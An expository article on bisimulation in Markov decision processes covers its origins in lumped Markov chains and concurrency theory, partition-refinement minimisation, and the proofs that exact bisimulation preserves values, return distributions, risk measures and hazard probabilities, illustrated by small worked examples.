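# Bisimulation as a safe state abstraction in Markov decision processes, and why it is too strict

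## Markov decision processes and the exact-match rule

Bisimulation is a rule for deciding when two states of a decision problem are so alike that a planner can treat them as one. It comes from concurrency theory, the study of systems that run side by side. In the 1990s, artificial intelligence researchers adopted it to shrink Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. A solution to the smaller problem also solves the original one. But two states qualify only if their numbers match exactly, which hardly ever happens in models built from data.

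### States, actions and value

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, observes the current state at each step, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. An MDP consists of a set of states, S; a set of actions, A; transition probabilities, where P(x | s, a) is the chance that the next state is x when the agent takes action a in state s; numerical rewards, R(s, a); and a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1.

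"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. If history matters, the modeller can usually include the relevant part in the state. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that including the last few steps is typically enough. Abel illustrates a Markov decision process with a grid of eleven open cells, taken from Russell and Norvig's textbook. The cells are the states, and the actions are up, down, left and right. Entering one cell gives a reward of 1, entering the cell below it gives −1, and every other move gives 0.

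A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Once the agent follows a policy, a run of the process produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return of that run is the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 received ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. Discounting also keeps the sum finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The return is random because the transitions are random. The value of a state under a policy is the mean return of runs that start there.

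An optimal policy gives every state the highest value that any policy can give it. These optimal values, V*, satisfy the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σₓ P(x | s, a) V*(x) ]

In words, the optimal value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the next states. Value iteration, the simplest way to solve the equation, starts with a guess of zero for every state and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge. Each pass visits every state, so it takes longer as the number of states grows. If it takes twenty yes-or-no facts to describe a state, there are just over a million states, and with thirty there are more than a billion.

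### Grouping states, carefully and carelessly

A state abstraction maps many states to one group, so that planning or learning can run on the groups instead. Abel gives the example of an agent in a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. The agent's position across the hallway does not affect how soon it can get out, so each row of cells across the hallway can form one group. If the hallway is 10 cells wide and 50 long, this grouping reduces 500 states to 50.

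Some groupings lose the Markov property. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example that groups two states, 2a and 2b, although 2a leads to state 3 and 2b leads to state 4. What happens after the group then depends on how the agent entered it, so no MDP on the groups is faithful to the original.

We can still write down an MDP for the groups. Abel's general recipe assigns the states in each group weights that add up to 1, then uses them to average the states' rewards and transition probabilities. With equal weights on 2a and 2b, the group moves to 3 half the time and to 4 half the time, although neither state behaves this way. Other weights give other MDPs, and the original problem doesn't determine which one to use.

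Bisimulation requires all the states in a group to have the same values for the quantities being averaged. Every choice of weights then gives the same MDP. The requirement is also necessary, because if two states in a group had different values, putting all the weight on one would give a different MDP from putting all the weight on the other.

### The two conditions

An equivalence relation divides the states into groups that do not overlap, called equivalence classes. Write s ~ t when s and t are in the same class, and write P(C | s, a) for the total probability of entering class C, that is, the sum of P(x | s, a) over all states x in C. The relation ~ is a bisimulation if, whenever s ~ t, two conditions hold for every action a:

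- Rewards: R(s, a) = R(t, a).
- Transitions: P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a) for every equivalence class C.

Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, explains that the transition condition requires the two states to have the same next-state distribution once distinctions within classes are ignored. Rosas also notes that the definition is strict, since both equalities must hold exactly and "left" in one state can be compared only with "left" in the other. The equalities must hold for every action, including those that no sensible policy would take.

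The definition is useful largely because its transition condition compares the probabilities of reaching classes, not individual states. Suppose that s leads to one parking space and t to another, and that the two spaces are alike in every respect that affects reward. The spaces then belong to the same class, so s and t have the same transition probabilities to classes, even though their probabilities to individual states are quite different. Similarly, in the hallway, "up" takes the agent from any cell in a row to the next row, though the cell it reaches depends on where it started, while "left" and "right" keep it in its row. If the rewards depend only on the row, the rows are the classes of a bisimulation.

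The groups then form their own MDP, the quotient MDP. Its states are the equivalence classes, and it keeps the original actions and discount factor. Its rewards and transition probabilities come from any member of each class, since all members agree. In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Dean and Givan (1997) showed how to construct a reduced MDP of this kind that is minimal in a well-defined sense and that a planner can use to solve the original.

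### Why the definition refers to itself

This definition tests a proposed division of all the states into classes. The division passes if the two conditions hold when applied with those classes. The definition is not a procedure for constructing the classes, because deciding whether s and t belong together requires the probability of entering each class, which depends on which states each class contains.

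More than one way of grouping states can be a bisimulation. Suppose states x and y both have reward 0 and a single action that always leads from x to y and from y to x. Putting them in one class passes the test, because their rewards match and each moves into that class with probability 1. Keeping them in separate classes also passes, because neither class then contains two distinct states to compare. For the same reason, the relation that equates each state only with itself is a bisimulation in any MDP, as *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) points out. It is the smallest bisimulation and does not reduce the number of states.

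Every MDP has a largest bisimulation. Two bisimulations on the same MDP can be combined by relating two states whenever a chain of links connects them, where each link joins a pair related by at least one of the two bisimulations. Each class of the combined relation is then a union of classes of the first bisimulation, and also a union of classes of the second. Two states joined by a single link have equal rewards and equal probabilities of entering each class of the bisimulation that relates them. Adding these probabilities shows that the two states also have equal probabilities of entering each class of the combined relation. Because equality is transitive, the same holds for any two states connected by a chain. The combined relation is therefore a bisimulation that contains both of the original ones.

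A finite MDP has only finitely many bisimulations, and combining them all in this way gives one that contains every other. Two states are bisimilar if this largest bisimulation relates them, or equivalently, if at least one bisimulation does. The states x and y are therefore bisimilar. An algorithm can find the largest bisimulation by starting with coarse groups of states and splitting them where the conditions fail, so it does not need to try every way of dividing the states.

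### A four-state example

*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) illustrates the definition with an MDP that has four states and one action. The adapted version used here fills in the numbers the paper left open and is small enough to solve by hand. Since there is only one action, solving it just means computing the value of each state. The discount factor is 0.9.

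| State | Reward per step | What happens next | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | stays in u for ever | 0 |
| v | 1 | stays in v for ever | 10 |
| s | 0 | moves to u with probability p, otherwise to v | 9(1 − p) |
| t | 0 | moves to u with probability q, otherwise to v | 9(1 − q) |

A state that the process never leaves, such as u or v, is called absorbing. By the Bellman equation, the value of s is 0.9 × (1 − p) × 10 = 9(1 − p), because s gives no immediate reward and leads with probability 1 − p to a state worth 10, which is discounted once by 0.9.

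States s and t are bisimilar exactly when p = q. State v earns 1 and the other states earn 0, so the reward condition puts v in a class of its own under any bisimulation. The probability of entering that class is 1 − p from s and 1 − q from t. If s and t are bisimilar, these probabilities must be equal, so p = q. Conversely, suppose p = q and take the classes {s, t}, {u} and {v}. Both s and t earn 0, enter {u} with probability p and {v} with probability 1 − p, and do not return to {s, t}. The conditions hold, so s and t are bisimilar.

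The argument depends heavily on the reward of v. Ferns and colleagues point out that if v earned 0 like the other three states, all four would be bisimilar whatever p and q were.

When p = q = 0.5, the quotient MDP has three states: {s, t} with reward 0, {u} with reward 0 and {v} with reward 1. From {s, t} the process moves to {u} or {v} with probability 0.5 each, and the other two states are absorbing. The value of {s, t} is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10) = 4.5, which is also the value of s and of t in the original MDP. If q changed by any amount while p stayed at 0.5, bisimulation would no longer allow s and t to be merged.

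### Two meanings of "safe"

Researchers call a state abstraction "safe" in two senses, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

In the older usage, a "safe" abstraction is one that does not make the solution worse, and the word does not refer to physical hazards. Dietterich (1999), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, gives five conditions for "the safe use of state abstractions" when a programmer has broken a task into subtasks. Each subtask may ignore part of the state; a robot choosing a route, for instance, can often ignore what it is carrying. Under these conditions, Dietterich's learning algorithm still converges to a policy in which each subtask does as well as it can, given how the subtasks below it behave. Abel reports a similar usage in Andre and Russell's work on the programming language ALisp, where a safe abstraction leaves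 out irrelevant parts of the state and preserves optimality. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the usage by establishing how value functions, bisimulation relations and other structures can be "safely transferred" between an abstract system and a concrete one.

In the other, everyday sense, a safe abstraction does not hide danger. The modeller marks some states as dangerous. *SafeAdapt* (2026), for example, divides the state space into safe states and unsafe ones, in which the agent is experiencing a safety violation. The abstraction then has to preserve the chance of ending up in an unsafe state, or the time the agent takes to reach a safe one. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a "safety abstraction" that keeps the labels on states, and with them the probability of meeting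 a safety requirement. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) proves that a bound on the expected number of steps before the agent reaches a safe set of states carries over from the bisimulation quotient to the original MDP. The proof assumes that the safe set of the quotient corresponds to that of the original.

That assumption matters. Suppose that u in the four-state example is the state of a robot that has crashed, and add a fifth state, w, in which the robot sits idle for ever, also with reward 0. Putting u and w in the same class satisfies both conditions, so they are bisimilar. Merging them is harmless for maximising reward, but the quotient MDP no longer contains the probability of a crash, because the crashed and idle states are now the same state. Bisimulation as defined above compares only rewards and transitions, so a danger that affects neither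 has no effect on the grouping.

The modeller can fix this by giving the crash its own reward or by requiring related states to carry the same label, so that "crashed" and "idle" never share a class. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) uses state labels as well as rewards. The properties of bisimulation it lists include value equivalence, which concerns the solution, and trace equivalence, which concerns the sequences of labels that a run can produce. An exact match that includes labels is safe in both senses.

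The difficulty comes from requiring an exact match. As Ferns and colleagues observe, the numbers in a probabilistic model usually come from experiments or approximate estimates, and two estimated probabilities will seldom match exactly even when the true ones do. Can a rule be safe in both senses and still find states to group when the model is only estimated?

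## From lumped Markov chains to minimal models, 1960 to 2003

The exact match first appeared in the theory of Markov chains, more than thirty years before its use in planning. Markov chains have states and transition probabilities but no actions or rewards. In their 1960 textbook *Finite Markov Chains*, John Kemeny and Laurie Snell worked out when, if a chain's states are grouped, the sequence of groups it visits is itself a Markov chain.

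### Lumped chains

When the states of a Markov chain are sorted into groups, the lumped chain records only which group the chain is in at each step. Tian and Kannan (2006), in *Lumpability and Commutativity of Markov Processes*, restate Kemeny and Snell's definition, under which a chain is lumpable for a given grouping if the lumped chain is itself a Markov chain, with the same transition probabilities whatever distribution the original chain starts from.

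Kemeny and Snell proved that this happens exactly when, for every pair of groups E and F, all states in E have the same total probability of moving into F. The condition is necessary because the chain might start in any state of E. If two of those states had different probabilities of moving into F, the lumped chain's first step would depend on which of them it started from. The condition is sufficient because, when the probabilities agree, knowing which state of E the chain is in does not help predict the next group. Bisimulation places the same condition on transitions when a process has a single action.

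A lumped chain is easier to analyse, and some answers carry over to it. For continuous-time chains, Tian and Kannan show that the long-run probability of a group in the lumped chain is the sum of the long-run probabilities of its states. But the lumpability theorem can only be used to test a grouping that someone has already proposed, and some groupings that pass are useless. If all the states are in one group, the chain moves from that group to itself with probability 1, so every chain is lumpable in this way. The analyst therefore has to decide beforehand which states to keep apart.

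### Matching moves without probabilities

In the 1970s, computer scientists who studied interacting programs arrived at a similar idea without probabilities. Robin Milner published a definition of "simulation" between programs in 1971. Roughly, one program simulates another if it can keep matching every move the other makes. The blog post *where simulation came from* (2025) quotes Milner's former doctoral student Davide Sangiorgi, who credits Milner with "decisive progress towards bisimulation" in that decade. In *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (2011), Sangiorgi adds that logicians and set theorists discovered bisimulation at roughly the same time.

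In *From bisimulation to representation learning via metrics*, Panangaden (2024) uses two vending machines to show what the idea adds. Both take a cup, then a pound, and then dispense tea or coffee. With one machine, the customer chooses the drink after paying. With the other, inserting the coin puts the machine into a state that allows only tea or one that allows only coffee. The two machines can produce the same sequences of events, but a customer who wants tea would notice the difference.

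Bisimulation distinguishes the two machines because it requires a match after every move. If s and t are related and s can move to s′, then t must have a move with the same label to some t′ that is related to s′, and the same must hold with s and t exchanged. After the coin, the second machine may be in a state that offers only tea, and the first machine has no such state.

Jeffrey (2011) recounts in *Robin Milner, 1934-2010* that Milner originally built the equivalence in layers. Layer 0 relates every process to every other. Two processes are related at layer n + 1 if each can match every move of the other so that the resulting processes are related at layer n. Milner counted two processes as equivalent if they were related at every layer. David Park, who was reading Milner's book while staying at his house, objected at breakfast one day that "this isn't a maximal fixed point".

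The problem arises when a process has infinitely many options. Suppose P's first move selects a whole number n, after which P makes exactly n more moves. Q has the same options, plus the option of continuing forever. P can match Q to any finite depth by selecting a large enough number, so the two are related at every layer. But if Q chooses to continue forever, P can only respond with a run that eventually stops, so the two are not bisimilar.

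The remedy was to define bisimilarity as the largest relation in which related processes can match each other's moves and stay related. Jeffrey stresses that this also gave researchers a new way to prove two processes bisimilar, because they need only find one bisimulation that relates them. In a finite MDP, the layers and the largest relation give the same answer, and the layers also provide an algorithm. Jeffrey traces the layers back to Edward Moore's 1956 method for minimising finite automata, which are machines with finitely many states.

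### Testing a black box

Kim Larsen and Arne Skou brought probabilities into bisimulation in 1989, with a journal version in 1991. As *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes* (van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues, 2005) describes it, their definition amounts to the transition condition without rewards. In an example from Panangaden, pressing button a in state s₀ leads to one of three states with probability 1/3 each. One accepts only button b, and the other two accept only button c. Pressing a in t₀ leads with probability 1/3 to a state that accepts only b, and with probability 2/3 to a single state that accepts only c. The two states reached from s₀ that accept only c belong to the same class, so their probabilities add up to 2/3, and s₀ and t₀ are bisimilar.

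Larsen and Skou also showed that an outsider could in principle detect every difference that this definition recognises. The outsider faces a black box with buttons and sees only whether the box accepts or refuses each press. Deng and Feng (2017), in *Probabilistic Bisimilarity as Testing Equivalence*, use a simplified set of tests, due to van Breugel and colleagues, with three building blocks:

- The empty test always succeeds.
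- A button test presses a given button and, if the box accepts, runs another test on the state that follows. If the box refuses, the test fails.
- A copying test makes two copies of the box in its current state and runs a test on each. It succeeds if both do, so the two probabilities of success multiply.

Copying lets the tester detect differences like the one between the vending machines. Suppose that, after a coin, box A accepts both "tea" and "coffee" with probability 0.5 and otherwise accepts neither, while box B accepts only "tea" with probability 0.5 and otherwise only "coffee". The tests "coin, then tea" and "coin, then coffee" each succeed half the time on either box. But if the tester inserts the coin, then copies the box and presses "tea" on one copy and "coffee" on the other, both presses succeed with probability 0.5 for box A and 0 for box B.

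For finite systems of this kind, two states are bisimilar exactly when they pass every test with the same probability. It is fairly easy to show that bisimilar states pass every test equally often. Deng and Feng prove the converse with some linear algebra. Take two states that pass every test equally often, and let xᵢ be the difference between their probabilities of entering class i after button a, where each class contains the states that no test can tell apart. If the states in class i pass a test with probability cᵢ, then pressing a and running that test gives the equation

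c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ = 0

Deng and Feng construct a test for which the non-zero cᵢ are all different. Running it on two copies replaces each cᵢ by its square, on three copies by its cube, and so on. With enough copies, these equations imply that xᵢ = 0 for every class with a non-zero cᵢ. Repeating the argument for the remaining classes shows that the two states enter every class with equal probability, so being indistinguishable by tests is a bisimulation.

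This result depends on the kind of system. Kwiatkowska and Norman studied processes that can also make internal choices without probabilities, and found that their testing equivalence was coarser than probabilistic bisimulation. An MDP has no such internal choices, since the state and action fix the probability of each next state.

### Pairing up the successors

The transition condition can also be written in terms of individual successors. A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution over pairs whose first member follows one distribution and whose second follows the other. States s and t satisfy the transition condition for action a exactly when some coupling of P(· | s, a) and P(· | t, a) puts all its probability on pairs of related states. Deng and Feng use a version that breaks both distributions into pieces and matches pieces of equal weight at related states.

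If such a coupling exists, the first member of a pair is in class C exactly when the second is, so s and t have the same probability of entering C. Conversely, if the class probabilities agree, we can build the coupling by giving each pair (x, y) with both states in the same class C the weight P(x | s, a) P(y | t, a) / P(C | s, a), leaving out classes with probability zero.

Here are couplings for s and t in the four-state example, where they move to u with probabilities p and q and otherwise to v:

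| Successor of s | Successor of t | p = 0.5, q = 0.5 | p = 0.5, q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | u | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v | v | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| v | u | 0 | 0.1 |

When q = 0.6, every coupling assigns a probability of at least 0.1 to mismatched pairs, because t moves to u more often than s does. Researchers later used the size of the mismatch to define distances between states.

### Why planners added rewards

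Verification and planning both needed smaller models, but for different purposes. Verification checks whether a system has some property, such as a low enough chance of failure. A model checker, a program that does this automatically, must handle a number of states that grows explosively with the size of the system. *Using Splitter Ordering Heuristics to Improve Bisimulation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Mohagheghi and Salehi, 2025) presents bisimulation as a way to ease this problem. The smaller model used in verification must have the same properties as the original, whereas planning looks for a good policy and so needs a smaller problem with the same solution.

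In their survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011, first published in 1999), Boutilier, Dean and Hanks explain why planners wanted to automate the reduction. An operations researcher often builds a compact model by hand, leaving out whatever seems irrelevant. But AI planning is meant for users without that expertise, who describe a problem by listing its features. The survey's example is an office robot with five possible locations, five levels of tidiness in the lab and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee, which already makes 400 states.

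Dean and Givan adapted the verification methods to this problem in 1997. *Equivalence Notions and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Dean and Greig, 2003) developed the approach and is the paper later researchers usually cite for bisimulation in MDPs. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, 2023) calls the addition of rewards "a minor modification".

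The reward condition is a small change to the formula, but without it the definition would be useless for planning. Larsen and Skou's tester learns about a process from the actions it refuses, and van Breugel and colleagues point out that if no process ever refused an action, all processes would be bisimilar. In an MDP as defined here, every action is available in every state, so without rewards or labels all the states would fall into one class. Rewards provide the distinctions between states that the analyst had to supply when using Kemeny and Snell's theorem.

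### Splitting blocks until nothing splits

Dean and Givan find the largest bisimulation by partition refinement, a method they adapted from work by David Lee and Mihalis Yannakakis in verification. A partition is a division of the states into non-overlapping blocks. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Put two states in the same block if they have the same reward for every action.
2. Look for a block C whose members have different probabilities of entering some block B under some action. Split C so that states stay together only if these probabilities are equal.
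3. Repeat step 2 until no block needs splitting.

The following MDP has eight states and two actions, a and b. The reward in each state is the same for both actions.

| State | Reward | Action a leads to | Action b leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 (0.5), 6 (0.5) | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 (0.5), 6 (0.5) | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 (0.5), 6 (0.5) | 7 (0.1), 6 (0.9) |
| 4 | 0 | 7 (0.8), 6 (0.2) | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 7 (0.3), 8 (0.5), 6 (0.2) | 5 |
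| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Grouping the states by reward gives two starting blocks, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {7, 8}. Under action a, states 4 and 5 enter {7, 8} with probability 0.8, while 1, 2, 3 and 6 cannot enter it in one step. The larger block therefore splits into {4, 5} and {1, 2, 3, 6}.

The block {1, 2, 3, 6} now splits into {1, 2, 3} and {6}, because under action a, states 1, 2 and 3 enter {4, 5} with probability 0.5 and state 6 never does. Finally, state 3 gets a block of its own, because under action b it enters {7, 8} with probability 0.1 and states 1 and 2 do not.

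No other block splits, so the final partition is {1, 2}, {3}, {4, 5}, {6} and {7, 8}, which reduces eight states to five. States 1 and 2 stay together even though action a can take one to state 4 and the other to state 5, because 4 and 5 are in the same block.

State 3 shows how strict the rule is. With a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal values are 10 for states 7 and 8, 7.2 for states 4 and 5, and 3.24 for states 1, 2 and 3. Action a is best in states 1, 2 and 3, and b is worth only 0.9 in state 3. A planner would lose nothing by merging these three states, but bisimulation keeps state 3 separate because of an action that an optimal policy never takes.

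Starting with action b instead gives the same final blocks. State 3 leaves the large block first, then {4, 5} separates from {1, 2, 6}, and then {1, 2} separates from {6}.

The order of the splits does not affect the final partition, because no split can separate two bisimilar states. Bisimilar states have equal rewards, so they start in the same block. As long as bisimilar states have stayed together, every block is a union of classes of the largest bisimulation. Bisimilar states enter each of those classes, and therefore each block, with equal probability, so the next split keeps them together. When the splitting stops, the blocks satisfy both conditions and so form a bisimulation. Since they also keep all bisimilar states together, they must be the classes of the largest bisimulation, which form the coarsest partition that satisfies both conditions.

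### What minimisation costs

A table of every transition probability has |A||S|² entries, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. A program can find every block that needs splitting in one pass through the table. Each pass that splits a block adds at least one more, and there can be at most |S| blocks, so the program needs at most |S| passes. The total number of steps is therefore O(|A||S|³), which means it grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the cube of the number of states. For 10 actions and 1,000 states, that is on the order of ten billion steps.

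In the worst case, minimisation takes more work than solving the original problem. A pass of value iteration, like a refinement pass, reads the table once. With a discount factor of 0.9, about 130 passes of value iteration reduce the initial error by a factor of a million, while refining 1,000 states could take nearly 1,000 passes. Minimisation is therefore most attractive when splitting finishes early or when people will use the smaller model many times. The order of the splits affects the running time but not the result, and Mohagheghi and Salehi propose rules of thumb for choosing it.

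Dean and Givan hoped to avoid the table. Their algorithm can work on a factored model, which describes states by variables and gives the probabilities variable by variable. One of their examples has three yes-or-no variables, A, B and C, and the reward is 1 when A is true and 0 otherwise. The next value of A depends on B only when A is false, B is true with probability 0.7 at every step, and C affects neither A nor B. The eight states reduce to three blocks, which short formulas describe: "A", "not A and B", and "not A and not B". A program can find these blocks without listing the states.

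In Dean and Givan's method, the number of splits grows at most linearly with the number of blocks in the final partition, and the number of checks grows at most quadratically. But each operation now manipulates logical formulas, which can be slow. They prove that finding the coarsest partition is NP-hard for factored models when formulas describe the blocks, even if the answer is short. This means that no known method is fast on every case. The difficulty lies in keeping the formulas as simple as possible.

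A program can save computation by splitting blocks more than necessary. Dean and Givan show that the resulting model is larger than needed but still leads to an optimal policy. They also show that several existing planning algorithms in effect do this. One of them drops only the variables that a quick check shows to be irrelevant, so its blocks cannot be finer for some values of a variable than for others. Splitting too little can leave states together that behave differently, so the resulting policy may not be optimal.

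Even a perfect splitting method may not produce a small model. Suppose a problem has thirty yes-or-no variables, and the reward is the sum of 1 if the first is true, 2 if the second is true, 4 if the third is true, and so on, doubling each time. Thirty numbers describe this reward, but no two states have the same reward, so the minimal model has as many states as the original, more than a billion. In *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, first published in 1997, Dean, Givan and Leach (2013) note that the minimal model can be exponentially larger than the factored description. They propose letting probabilities within a block differ by a small tolerance.

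## What an exact match preserves, including risk

A tolerance would let a planner merge more states, but the match would no longer be exact. An exact match guarantees that bisimilar states have the same whole distribution of outcomes, so they carry the same risks as well as the same average reward.

### Values and optimal policies

Suppose the agent has only n steps left, and write Vₙ(s) for the highest expected discounted reward it can collect from s in that time. V₀ is 0 in every state, and

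Vₙ₊₁(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σₓ P(x | s, a) Vₙ(x) ]

We can prove by induction that bisimilar states have equal Vₙ for every n. They have equal V₀. Now assume they have equal Vₙ, so that all the states in a class C share one value, Vₙ(C). Collecting the terms of the sum class by class gives

Σₓ P(x | s, a) Vₙ(x) = Σ_C P(C | s, a) Vₙ(C)

If s ~ t, the transition condition makes the right-hand side the same for s and t, and the reward condition gives R(s, a) = R(t, a). Every action therefore has the same value in both states, and so the maximum over actions is also the same. As n grows, Vₙ converges to V*, so V*(s) = V*(t).

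The same argument shows that Q*(s, a) = Q*(t, a) for every action a, where Q* is the value of taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. The actions therefore have the same ranking in both states, with the same differences in value between them.

Value iteration on the quotient MDP does the same arithmetic with one entry per class, so the optimal value of a class equals V* for each of its members. An optimal policy for the quotient also gives an optimal policy for the full MDP, in which the agent takes, in each state, the action assigned to that state's class. Repeating the induction with the assigned action in place of the maximum shows that the agent earns V* from every state. In the eight-state example, action a is best for the class {1, 2} in the quotient and for states 1 and 2 in the original.

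### Groupings that survive a Bellman update

The induction works because a function that is constant on each class is still constant on each class after a Bellman update, the operation that value iteration repeats. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, call a set of functions complete if updating any member gives another member. They proved that the functions that are constant on each group of a partition form a complete set exactly when the partition is a bisimulation.

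Two test functions show why other partitions fail. Suppose s and t are in the same group but have different rewards for action a. Updating the function that is 0 everywhere gives the reward function, which is not constant on the group. Now suppose the rewards match, but s and t have different probabilities of entering some group C. Updating the function that is 1 on C and 0 elsewhere gives R(s, a) + γP(C | s, a), which again differs between s and t.

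Completeness matters when a program learns from a fixed batch of recorded steps. In fitted Q-iteration, the program adds each recorded reward to the discounted value of the next state under its current estimate, fits a function from an allowed set to these targets, and repeats. Chen and Jiang's guarantee for this method assumes the allowed set is complete. A weaker condition, realizability, requires only that the set contain Q*.

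Splitting groups always preserves realizability, but it can break completeness. In the eight-state example, suppose we split {4, 5} into {4} and {5} but leave 1 and 2 together. Q* is still constant on every group, but the partition is no longer a bisimulation, because action a takes state 1 into {4} half the time and never takes state 2 there. A designer who splits one group may therefore have to split others to preserve completeness.

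### From averages to whole runs

Equal values are equal means, and risk depends on more than the mean. Consider an agent whose policy is defined on classes. Its choices may be random and may depend on the classes, actions and rewards so far, but not on which member of a class it is in. Starting from a state in class C₀, the probability that it takes action a₀, enters C₁, takes a₁ and enters C₂ is

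π(a₀ | C₀) × P(C₁ | C₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | C₀, a₀, C₁) × P(C₂ | C₁, a₁)

where π(a | …) is the probability that the policy chooses a after the history shown. Rewards do not appear separately because the class and action determine them.

Induction extends this to runs of any length. Assume that every sequence of n further steps has the same probability from all members of a class, whatever came before. For a sequence of n + 1 steps, the probabilities of the first action and of entering C₁ depend only on the class. By assumption, the rest of the sequence is equally likely from every member of C₁. Every finite sequence of classes, actions and rewards therefore has the same probability from bisimilar states.

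Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009), in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, proved a version of this result for actions fixed in advance and conjectured that a similar analysis would work for policies that react to the state. *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that bisimilar states have the same distribution of binned returns under any policy defined on classes.

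The sequences must record classes rather than individual states, because bisimilar states can lead to different states in the same class, as states 1 and 2 do in the eight-state example.

Is the converse true, so that two states with the same distribution over reward sequences must be bisimilar? Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, introduce bisimulation in roughly this way, as a match between reward sequences for every sequence of actions. But an example from Castro and colleagues shows that bisimulation asks for more:

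- State s earns 0 and moves to t₁ or t₂ with equal probability. Both earn 1, but t₁ leads to a state that earns 1 for ever, and t₂ to a state that earns 2 for ever.
- State s′ earns 0 and always moves to t′, which earns 1 and then leads to one of those two kinds of state with equal probability.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 9 or 17.1 with equal probability from either starting state. But s and s′ are not bisimilar, because the uncertainty resolves one step earlier from s.

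With only one action, this distinction doesn't affect the return. Now suppose that t₁, t₂ and t′ also offer an exit to a state that earns 1.5 forever. Any sequence of actions fixed in advance still gives the same distribution of rewards from s as from s′. But an agent that starts in s can take the exit from t₁ and decline it in t₂, and average 1.75 per step from then on. From s′ it averages 1.5 whatever it does. The value of s is 15.075 and that of s′ is 13.05, so a planner that merged them would get the values wrong, which makes the extra strictness necessary here.

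### Equal risk measures and equal hazards

Two bisimilar states give the same probability to every finite sequence of rewards, so the discounted reward collected in the first n steps has the same distribution from both. The rewards after step n can change the return by at most a constant times γⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The full return therefore has the same distribution from both states, and every law-invariant risk measure has the same value for both.

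Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give two common examples. One is the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The other is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at level τ is the average of the worst fraction τ of outcomes:

CVaR_τ = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ F⁻¹(u) du

Here F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile of the return, the smallest number such that at least a fraction u of runs return that much or less. CVaR at τ = 0.05 is the average return over the worst 5% of runs. It equals the mean at τ = 1 and approaches the worst case as τ falls to 0.

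A hazard may not affect the return, so risk needs a separate argument. If bisimilar states must carry the same labels, each class is either entirely hazardous or entirely free of the hazard, and the sequence of classes shows whether a run has entered it. The chance of entering the hazard within n steps is the sum of the probabilities of all n-step class sequences that include a hazardous class, and this sum is the same for bisimilar states. As n grows, it rises to the chance of ever entering the hazard, which is therefore also the same for bisimilar states.

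This argument uses no discounting, so a failure a thousand steps away counts in full. Bisimilar states also have the same distribution over the time of first entry and the same probability of any combination of hazards and rewards, such as crashing after earning at least 5. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* uses discounted reachability, in which later entries count for less, and bisimilar states have the same value under that measure too.

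### Copying any policy from a bisimilar state

These results don't hold if the policy treats bisimilar states differently. In the eight-state example, consider a policy that takes action a everywhere except in state 5, where it takes b, which keeps the agent there forever. From state 1, action a can lead to state 4 and then to the rewarding states 7 and 8, so state 1 has value 3.24. From state 2, the agent either gets stuck in state 5 or ends in state 6, so state 2 has value 0.

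An agent that starts in state 2 can still obtain everything this policy achieves from state 1, by following a different policy. In general, let s ~ t, and let π be any policy, including one that remembers the past or treats bisimilar states differently. The agent starts in t but keeps track of an imagined run that started in s. At each step, it does the following:

1. Choose the action a that π would choose after the imagined run so far.
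2. Take that action, and observe which class C the real state enters.
3. Draw the next imagined state from C, giving each state x in C the probability P(x | y, a) / P(C | y, a), where y is the current imagined state.

The real and imagined states are always in the same class, so the real state enters C with probability P(C | y, a). Multiplying this by the probability in step 3 gives P(x | y, a), the chance that a real run moves from y to x. The imagined run therefore has the same distribution as a real run from s under π. The real run has the same classes and rewards as the imagined one, so its returns and hazards also have the same distribution as those of a run from s under π.

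Suppose the agent is in state 2 and imagines starting in state 1. It takes action a and lands in state 5. The only state in the class {4, 5} that action a can reach from state 1 is state 4, so the imagined state becomes 4. The policy takes a in state 4, so the agent takes a in state 5 and does not get stuck.

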